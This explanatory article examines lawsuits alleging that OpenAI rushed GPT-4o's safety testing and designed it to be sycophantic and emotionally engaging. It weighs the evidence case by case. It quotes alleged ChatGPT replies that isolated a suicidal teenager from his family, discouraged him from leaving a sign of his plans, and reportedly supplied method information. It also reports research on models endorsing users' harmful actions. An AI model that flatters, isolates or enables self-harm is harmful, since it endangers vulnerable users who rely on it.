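# The Tech Justice Law Project's allegations about GPT-4o's rushed release and sycophantic design

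## Who is suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, and where do the cases stand?

GPT-4o is an artificial intelligence model that OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, until August 2025, and the company updated it several times during that period. Families and users have since sued OpenAI in California, alleging that conversations with the model drove some people to suicide and others into delusions. Much of their case concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users whether or not what they say has merit.

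Many of these suits come from the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), a US litigation and advocacy organisation led by the lawyer Meetali Jain and now called Tech Justice Law. It usually works with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to sue technology companies over harm to vulnerable users. In October 2024 the two sued the chatbot maker Character.AI in what they describe as the first wrongful death suit against an AI company in the United States. They treated the chatbot as a consumer product with a dangerous design, and they take the same approach to OpenAI. Their suits allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google, and that it gave the model memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement to make users dependent.

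### The first case and the seven that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reported that within a day of the filing, the family's lawyers were promising to prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for profit.

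TJLP helped to start the Raine case and then left it. The original complaint lists lawyers from TJLP and from the law firm Edelson PC. The Raines amended it in autumn 2025, and the cover of the amended version lists only Edelson. In a petition of 14 November 2025, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), TJLP said that it had begun investigating in the summer of 2025 and had been "involved in all aspects" of preparing and filing the original complaint, but was "no longer counsel". It gave no reason or date for leaving, but the petition's date means that it left within twelve weeks of filing the original complaint. An allegation that appears only in the amended complaint is therefore Edelson's and the family's, not TJLP's.

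On 6 November 2025, TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more complaints. The Lanier Law Firm joined them in the Shamblin case. The details below come from the petition and TJLP's press release from that day (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

| Case | Person at its centre | Who is suing | Where filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine, 16, California; died by suicide | His parents | San Francisco |
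| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23, Texas; died by suicide | His parents | Los Angeles |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17, Georgia; died by suicide | A parent, Cedric Lacey | San Francisco |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26, Florida; died by suicide | A parent, Karen Enneking | San Francisco |
| Fox | Joe Ceccanti, 48, Oregon; died by suicide | His wife, Kate Fox | Los Angeles |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin, 30, Wisconsin; survived | Himself | San Francisco |
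| Madden | Hannah Madden, 32, North Carolina; survived | Herself | Los Angeles |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48, Ontario, Canada; survived | Himself | Los Angeles |

According to their lawyers, the seven people in the November cases first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, recipes, writing, research, work or spiritual guidance, not companionship, and it became a confidant over time. The lawyers say the three survivors developed what they call "AI-related delusional disorder". Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* lists involuntary commitment, damage to professional reputations, and debt among the consequences.

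The plaintiffs in all eight cases blame GPT-4o specifically and date the deaths and other harms to April 2025 or later. The model had been on the market for almost a year by April 2025, the month OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update to it.

### What the plaintiffs claim in law

The plaintiffs' core claim is design defect, meaning that ChatGPT was dangerous because of how OpenAI designed it. They also claim failure to warn, alleging that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger and did not tell users or parents. They bring both claims under strict liability, which does not require them to show that the company was careless, and under negligence, which does. They also accuse OpenAI of unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. In the five cases where someone died, relatives are suing for wrongful death to recover for their own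 loss, and are also pursuing the claims that the dead person could have brought.

The November suits are civil, although news reports also mentioned "assisted suicide" and "involuntary manslaughter", which sound like criminal charges. The terms arise from claims of negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a plaintiff use the breach of a statute to help establish negligence. The Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Fox complaints all cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblin complaint also cites the manslaughter statute.

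The plaintiffs are seeking money through the injury and death claims. Only the unfair competition claim targets the product itself, because it allows a court to order a company to change how it does business.

A complaint opens a case by stating what the plaintiffs intend to prove. When TJLP and its partner filed their petition in November 2025, OpenAI had not filed an answer in any of the eight cases, and discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff, had not begun. The lawyers had therefore written the complaints without any internal OpenAI records obtained through these cases. TJLP's press release says the lawsuits "show" that OpenAI compressed its safety testing, but "allege" would have been accurate.

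Press coverage can falsely seem to confirm the allegations. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawsuits accuse OpenAI of launching GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic". That sentence is almost word for word the same as one in TJLP's press release. It accurately reports what the plaintiffs allege but doesn't independently support the allegation.

### Twelve cases before one judge

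The eight suits were spread across two counties, so different judges might rule differently on the same questions. The two organisations petitioned for coordination, a California procedure that puts related cases from different counties before a single judge for shared work such as witness interviews and legal motions. Coordinated cases stay separate and can still have separate trials. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and said they were looking into dozens of further claims.

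The petition also covered the Raine case, although TJLP was no longer involved in that case. The Raines objected, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of four newer cases that had been added to the request. OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition. After a hearing on 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February and coordinated twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

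Judge Murphy did not set out the Raines' reasons, but the order clearly disadvantaged a family that had sued first, because it froze all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. Until then, the parties could not file discovery motions or ask the court to dismiss claims, though they still had to confer in good faith over document disputes. OpenAI had already asked for a stay, and the judge cancelled the 19 February hearing on that request because the order had made it unnecessary. Coordination therefore gave OpenAI the pause it wanted, at least for a while. TJLP had also wanted coordination, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* welcomed the order as a more efficient way to press "systemic claims" about how OpenAI designed and deployed GPT-4o.

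The coordinated cases are before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In early August 2026, he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs of four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned that he would rearrange the team if its members failed to cooperate. Microsoft was also a defendant by then. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

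At least one related suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is outside the group and in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because the state proceeding would not resolve all of the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The federal court may therefore reach some of the same questions as the state court.

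### Product, speech and Section 230

Several legal questions could narrow the cases, or end some of them, before anyone hears evidence about GPT-4o. The biggest is whether ChatGPT is a product, since strict product liability does not apply to services. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) noted in May that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". In December, the San Francisco Focal still described whether ChatGPT is a product as a central question, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, presented the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

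Courts have disagreed on whether chatbots and social media platforms count as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the 2024 case that TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought against Character.AI, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for the purposes of the suit because the family's allegations concerned specific design features. In 2023, a California state court found Facebook more like a service and dismissed a negligent design claim. If the court hearing the OpenAI cases reaches the same conclusion about ChatGPT, the plaintiffs' negligence claims could suffer as well as their strict liability claims. Also in 2023, a federal court in northern California considered whether each challenged feature of social media platforms resembled a product. None of these decisions binds Judge Schulman. But claims about specific features have survived, which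 helps explain why the complaints against OpenAI say more about individual features, such as memory and human-like mannerisms, than about ChatGPT as a whole.

OpenAI is also likely to raise a free speech defence. TJLP and its partner predicted in their petition that it would rely on the First Amendment, as Character.AI had done in *Garcia*. The court in that case accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. It left undecided whether the chatbot's output was itself protected speech, saying only that it was not prepared to hold that it was. Bloomberg Government overstated the ruling when it reported that the judge had "rejected" the argument that the amendment protects a chatbot's output.

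OpenAI may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from civil claims over content that other people supply. Social media companies have used this defense successfully, but it fits a chatbot less well because ChatGPT writes its own replies rather than passing on other users' posts. Plaintiffs in such cases also increasingly target design features to avoid Section 230.

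Even if the plaintiffs won all of these points, they would face another difficulty. Design defect cases often depend on whether the maker could have chosen a safer design, and the National Law Review article notes that a harmful answer is hard to trace to a design choice because no programmer wrote it. The article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers cannot say at a precise level why a model picks one word over another. This problem weakens claims about individual replies the most. It matters much less for claims about memory or a failure to cut off dangerous conversations, because people at OpenAI made those choices.

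### Later suits by TJLP and by the states

More private suits followed in 2026. In May, the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, sued over GPT-4o's role in his drug use. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) described that role as a "drug coach". In June, a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) followed in July. The defendants are OpenAI, Altman and, as in the original Raine complaint, unnamed employees and investors.

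In October TJLP, by then renamed, filed four more suits in San Francisco, on top of about a dozen earlier ones counted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In a press release about three of them, Tech Justice Law (2026) said it expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026 after what his family's lawyers describe as months of dark philosophical conversation with ChatGPT. The conversations took place well after GPT-4o had stopped being the default model, so the case may centre on its successors. The suit relies on the same theory, that OpenAI designs its chatbot to maximise engagement.

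State governments have taken up parts of the argument too. Florida sued in June 2026, and a federal judge later returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits of their own. Their main charge is instead that OpenAI falsely told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. But they also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, and they cite sycophancy and the mimicry of human emotion as evidence that it set out to build dependency. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight states share outside lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical, so their agreement is weak corroboration.

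## Did OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing short to beat Google?

OpenAI squeezed one set of safety tests on GPT-4o into about a week, and insiders told reporters that it chose the launch date to upstage Google. The plaintiffs also say that Altman personally overruled his safety staff and that the lost testing time helps explain why people later came to harm, but there is much less public evidence for those two claims.

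### What the plaintiffs allege

In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the Raines allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. They say OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May, and the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its dangers before release.

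TJLP makes nearly the same allegation in two of its own complaints from 2026. Michael Lines's *Complaint* (2026) concerns a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in spring 2025. The Carrier *Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, who died by suicide that July. Both contrast GPT-4o's single week of safety testing with the more than six months OpenAI spent on safety evaluations of an earlier model, GPT-4.

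The Raines attribute the claim about one week of testing to "reports" but give no source for the claim that Altman overruled his staff.

### Where the story comes from

Most of the quotations come from a July 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through testing to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

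The Raines also quote OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests new models for catastrophic risks, as admitting that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Both phrases come from a representative of the team who spoke to the Post anonymously, and the Raines leave out the rest of his answer. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests. His team had held practice runs in the preceding weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities. In April he had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

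OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future. These are OpenAI's assurances about its own work, but the fallback plan is a specific claim that the plaintiffs' lawyers can check against its records. If that claim is true, the launch date did not commit OpenAI to releasing an untested model. The Post also reported that the employees who were dismayed by the rush had expected GPT-4o to pass the safety tests.

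Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a second account that October in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, based on interviews with current and former employees and others who knew the company. Their sources said the testing took nine days, with staff working more than 20 hours a day. They also supported the claim about Google, saying that OpenAI knew what its rival had planned for 14 May and scheduled its own event to draw attention away. By launch day, the safety team had reached a preliminary view that GPT-4o was safe but had not finished or verified all of its testing. OpenAI disputed this account and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

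This account differs from the Raines' on who refused the extra time. A source told Kahn and colleagues that safety teams had pleaded with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that she had said the date could not change. Murati may have been passing on Altman's decision. But neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues reported that he overruled safety staff on GPT-4o, or that OpenAI had planned months of testing for it or a launch later in the year. Kahn and colleagues did report that Altman pushed out a different model, o1, over staff objections. OpenAI unveiled o1 in September 2024.

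The comparison with GPT-4 also has a weakness, because the Lines and Carrier complaints rely on a Financial Times article published on 10 April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, when OpenAI was preparing newer models. The complaints also quote a tester from that article who called the reduced testing time "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". The lawyers present these quotes as comments on GPT-4o, but the tester may have been talking about one of the newer models.

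### What the resignations show

The Raines write that the launch triggered an "immediate exodus" of safety researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the day after it. But he had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and the Post reported that he had been absent from the company since Altman's return that month. TJLP's lawyers add that Altman had "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches, citing an article from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out.

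Jan Leike, who resigned a few days later, is more useful to the plaintiffs. He wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing "the past years", not one launch. He and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than GPT-4o. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported sources' claims that OpenAI had never delivered the share it had promised for such work. These complaints are evidence of the company's priorities, but they offer little evidence of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

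The Raines' third witness is William Saunders, a research engineer who described safety work done to meet shipping dates as "rushed and not very solid". They introduce his remark with "After the rushed launch", but Saunders had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he cannot have seen the final tests.

### What OpenAI tested, and when

OpenAI did more safety testing than press accounts of a single week might suggest. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's public report on the model's safety tests, describes work with more than 100 outside red teamers from early March to late June 2024. In the first of four phases, they used single exchanges. They added longer conversations in the second and used them throughout the last two. The subjects they tested included self-harm and the risk that users would treat the model as human.

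Red teaming had therefore been under way for about two months by 13 May. The compressed testing was done under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. Even that testing ran throughout the model's development, according to OpenAI, and ended with a "final sweep" before launch. The single week probably refers to that sweep.

Some of the system card's details help the plaintiffs, though. Red teaming continued for about six weeks after the model's public release. OpenAI says it released GPT-4o in stages, with a version in May that produced only text while it held back speech for further work. But in all four phases, the red teamers tested versions that produced speech. OpenAI devoted much less of the card to text, where it said it had found no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4. Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed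 the model only after the text version was out. They looked for dangerous autonomy and scheming against human oversight, neither of which is at issue in these lawsuits.

The card also has a short section on emotional reliance. OpenAI had noticed early testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It called these cases apparently benign but said it needed to study how such effects developed over longer periods. It warned that users might come to need less human contact, and that a model that can remember personal details could encourage "over-reliance and dependence". OpenAI reported no measurements of this risk and no safeguards against it.

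This passage supports the claim that OpenAI failed to warn users better than the remark about the party does. OpenAI had seen signs of attachment during testing and understood why they might matter, but it did not publish its concerns until 8 August 2024, almost three months after launch. Publishing them makes it harder to argue that the company hid the risk altogether, though a technical document may not count as a warning to a 16-year-old or his parents.

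### Would more testing time have caught the problem?

The Preparedness Framework covered four kinds of risk in 2024: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. None of its tests measured whether GPT-4o would flatter a deluded user or keep a suicidal user talking. OpenAI would have learned almost nothing about the harms in these cases from a few more weeks of the same tests, though it would have learned more about bioweapons.

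Of the risks in OpenAI's safety framework, persuasion comes closest to sycophancy. OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted people's political opinions, and rated the model just over the line into "medium" risk. According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the rating might be "high". Under its own rules, OpenAI could not have released a model rated "high" until safeguards brought the risk down. OpenAI replied that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings. If the researcher was right, more time for testing might well have delayed the launch. But a persuasion test measures whether a model can change someone's mind, whereas a sycophantic model goes along with what the user already believes, so GPT-4o could have passed a test for one and failed a test for the other. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the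 framework, as Fortune (2025) reported that April.

The plaintiffs' case is also harder to make because OpenAI had changed GPT-4o by the time most of the alleged harms occurred. Lines's lawyers say updates in November 2024 and January 2025 made the model more human-like and engaging. No test in May 2024 could have examined those versions.

OpenAI lacked a suitable test and built one only after GPT-4o had stopped being the default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, introduced new evaluations for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The August version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, gave acceptable replies 50.7% of the time on emotional reliance and 27.3% on mental health. An update on 3 October raised those scores to 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built the tests around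 cases that its models were handling badly, so the low scores do not show how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

These results weaken the claim about the rushed week, since OpenAI still had no such tests when it released GPT-5 fifteen months later. But they help the plaintiffs' wider case. OpenAI had written about emotional reliance in August 2024, and it made large improvements within two months of measuring the problem. The lawyers could argue that the company tested for the wrong dangers, which would be better supported than the complaint that it tested too quickly.

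Altman defended a different approach to safety in a TED interview on 11 April 2025, which the Raines quote. He said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". This works best when mistakes do little harm and users report them, but someone in a crisis can be seriously harmed by replies that please them and may not report the problem.

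### The 73.5% score and long conversations

The Raines have some evidence that better testing would have exposed a relevant flaw. They cite the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, which includes scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100% for requests about self-harm instructions on a test of single prompts, but 73.5% on a test using longer conversations. The Raines conclude that OpenAI had created an "illusion of perfect safety scores" by testing GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts.

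OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days earlier, gives matching scores for GPT-4o and explains the tests. Each score is the share of replies that a grading model did not judge unsafe. The table compares GPT-4o with three newer OpenAI models.

| Model | Standard test: self-harm | Harder test: self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% |
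| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.9% |

The second test used longer conversations, but OpenAI also deliberately made it more challenging, with less straightforward requests, and expected lower scores. All four models did worse on it, so the Raines cannot attribute all of GPT-4o's drop to longer conversations. The score also does not mean that GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to a quarter of such requests in everyday use.

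Even so, GPT-4o lost 26.5 points, while the other models lost between 8 and 10. It was clearly worse at handling difficult conversations about self-harm, which the standard test had not shown. It is less clear how much this result reveals about the launch. OpenAI did not specify which version of GPT-4o it had tested, and it introduced the harder test only with ChatGPT agent, more than a year after GPT-4o's release. The Raines also overlook the longer conversations that red teamers held in 2024, although OpenAI published no separate score for those.

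On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said, for example, that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that broke its rules after many messages. The Raines' amended complaint quotes the post, which supports the plaintiffs' account of how the conversations went wrong.

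The post does not establish when OpenAI learned of the weakness. The company said only that it did so "over time", and the Raines allege that this was either during the shortened testing or in the months that followed. The decision to launch looks much worse if OpenAI already knew. If it found out later, the important question is why it kept GPT-4o on the market without a warning. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests that simulate extended conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

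### What the 2026 testimony adds

TJLP's 2026 complaints draw on press reports of testimony that spring in *Musk v. Altman*, a suit by Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review.

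The lawyers use this testimony to argue that Altman had a habit of bypassing safety checks. It makes their account more plausible, but none of it, as they present it, clearly concerns GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo was an earlier model, and Toner lost her board seat after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, before GPT-4o launched. The complaints do not identify which model Murati meant. She was still chief technology officer in May 2024 and reportedly told the safety teams that the launch date could not move. Her evidence could settle whether Altman made that decision.

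## Were memory, empathy and agreement designed to make users dependent?

The plaintiffs' other main claim, which does not depend on the launch date, is that OpenAI built GPT-4o to make people rely on it emotionally. To prove this, they would have to show that the model had the features they describe, that those features foster dependence, and that OpenAI meant them to. OpenAI's descriptions largely confirm the features, and research partly supports a link with dependence, but there is little public evidence of intent.

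### The features the plaintiffs blame

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines blame GPT-4o's memory, human-like empathy, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability for making users dependent. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* for Jacob Irwin makes the same argument, often in the same words.

The memory feature stores details about a user for use in later conversations. OpenAI turned it on by default, and Adam Raine left it on. His parents say GPT-4o used it to record his principles, tastes and beliefs, then wrote replies that would resonate with him.

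OpenAI announced a trial of ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024 and opened it to most paying subscribers at the end of April, two weeks before GPT-4o's launch, so the Raines are wrong to say the company introduced memory "through GPT-4o". OpenAI did not invent memory for that model, but the two could still have done harm in combination. OpenAI made a bigger change on 10 April 2025, when it began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations as well as its saved notes. Adam died the next day, so that change cannot explain the months before, and it matters more for people whose crises came later that spring.

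TJLP's lawyers also mix up two meanings of "memory". In the Irwin complaint, they define it partly as a model's tendency to "recall and reproduce specific training data". Researchers usually call that memorisation, such as when a model repeats a passage from a book it was trained on. It is unrelated to saved notes about Irwin. The lawyers go on to describe the right feature, so this looks like a drafting error that doesn't affect their theory.

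The plaintiffs say empathetic phrases such as "I understand" and "I can see how much pain you're in" blur the line between generated text and real care. They say sycophantic replies win users' trust and lead them to disclose more, while closing lines such as "I'm here if you want to talk more" keep the conversation going. They argue that this is especially dangerous for teenagers, who crave social connection and are still learning to recognise manipulation.

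Some of these features are not specific to GPT-4o. Chatbots are available at any hour, and earlier versions of ChatGPT also wrote in the first person. The complaint about sycophancy is more distinctive. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it released after Adam's death.

### Adam Raine's conversations

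Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and his numbness after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. In December he told it he found the possibility of suicide calming. According to his parents, he described four suicide attempts to ChatGPT between 22 March and 4 April 2025. He died on 11 April.

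The exchanges in which ChatGPT came between Adam and his family best fit the plaintiffs' theory. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". After a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it urged him not to leave one in view and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

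These replies combine several of the features. ChatGPT claimed to know Adam better than his family did, spoke as a friend who would always be there, and endorsed his reluctance to confide in anyone else. The Raines separately allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help with a farewell letter. Those allegations aren't necessary to the dependence claim, but they make the case much more serious.

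The Raines say Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March. Their message counts are less consistent. In different places, they write that he was having more than 300 "chats" a day by April, that he sent over 300 messages in a single day, and that the total passed 650 a day. The figures may be compatible, because the largest covers messages "exchanged", which would include ChatGPT's replies, but the lawyers do not say whether 300 was a daily average or one day's peak. The increase alone also cannot show that ChatGPT caused Adam's decline, since a teenager whose crisis was worsening for other reasons might have written more too.

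They also say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That comparison needs care because ChatGPT's replies were probably much longer than his messages, and the count could include advice to call a suicide hotline.

The Raines have a stronger point about what OpenAI could detect. They say its moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet OpenAI never cut off a conversation. By comparison, ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books. The lawyers don't explain how they obtained the scores. They also say the system gave an alarming photograph from Adam's last night a self-harm score of 0%. If so, OpenAI's detection failed that night, and at other times it worked but OpenAI hadn't connected it to an effective response.

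### What OpenAI's rules told ChatGPT to do

The Raines say OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to keep suicidal users talking. They allege that ChatGPT once had to refuse any discussion of suicide, and that OpenAI dropped this protection in the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch. The Raines say a revision on 12 February 2025 weakened the rules again by removing self-harm from a list of "disallowed content".

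The full texts give a different picture.

| Rules | Self-harm content | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | No instruction in the passage the Raines quote |
| May 2024 Model Spec | Must not encourage or enable self-harm | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; do not "change or quit the conversation" |
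| February 2025 Model Spec | Must not encourage or enable self-harm; always advise immediate help if danger is imminent | Similar advice in more detail; "never change or quit the conversation" |

The 2022 rule was narrower than the Raines suggest. It covered requests for "inappropriate content", a category that also included hate speech and the glorification of violence, according to Fortune (2023). Someone who confides that they feel suicidal is not clearly asking for such content. OpenAI may have had other instructions for those conversations, since *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) says the company was publishing only the part of its guidelines on political and controversial topics. The guidelines were instructions for the human reviewers who rated the model's answers, and did not themselves make ChatGPT end conversations.

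OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) kept a ban on enabling self-harm, which neither users nor developers could override. They could override the instruction not to quit the conversation, which was only a default. In OpenAI's sample conversations, the model refuses to provide suicide methods, and it gives a user who feels suicidal a hotline number and suggests talking to someone they trust. A model can refuse dangerous information and still keep talking, although the Raines call the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction". OpenAI's examples of bad replies include one that changes the subject because the model doesn't "feel comfortable talking about this", which suggests the instruction not to quit was meant to stop ChatGPT from dismissing people.

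The date also matters less than it seems to, because GPT-4o, launched five days after the draft, cannot have been trained on the finished text. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts came from guidance it had already used in training. GPT-4o may have learned similar behaviour from that older guidance.

The Raines' account of the 2025 revision is weaker still. In the version published that February, OpenAI (2025) gave the self-harm ban its own heading, "Do not encourage self-harm", and again did not let users override it. The Raines acknowledge the ban but say OpenAI knew it was ineffective. They put more weight on a softer instruction nearby, to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the revision was meant to promote customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom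 while keeping guardrails against real harm.

They also get the order of events wrong on one point. They say the rushed launch left OpenAI with contradictory rules, including one that forbade the model to ask users what they intended. In the 2024 draft, OpenAI told the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The restriction they describe comes from a passage about illicit behaviour in the 2025 version, published nine months after the launch.

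Even so, the plaintiffs have a real argument about the instruction to stay in the conversation. Neither version's mental health guidance covers users who keep returning for hours or describe one attempt after another. OpenAI later admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so a model that followed the instruction would have kept talking to users just as it became less reliable. The Raines also cite an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell suicidal users it is not human, cannot give them the support they need, and wants them to contact someone they trust or a crisis line. OpenAI's Model Spec had listed a rather similar reply, beginning "I am not a therapist", as a violation.

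The worst replies the Raines quote would have broken either version of OpenAI's rules. That weakens their claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", at least if the design means the written rules. But it doesn't defeat their design defect claim, because a product can be defective when it fails to do what its maker wanted.

### Do these features foster dependence?

The research closest to these cases is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, released by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. Jason Phang and colleagues used automated tools to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional use, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

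A companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, was a randomised trial in which 981 people used GPT-4o for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

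The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for a few minutes a day but did not otherwise control how much they used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The results that came from random assignment fit the plaintiffs' theory less well. Voice users were initially less dependent than text users, though that advantage faded with heavy use, and personal conversations tended to produce slightly less dependence than open-ended ones. The trial did not compare ChatGPT with and without its memory feature, or more and less sycophantic versions of the model.

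*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in Science by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and others from Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or other harmful behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received sycophantic replies about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

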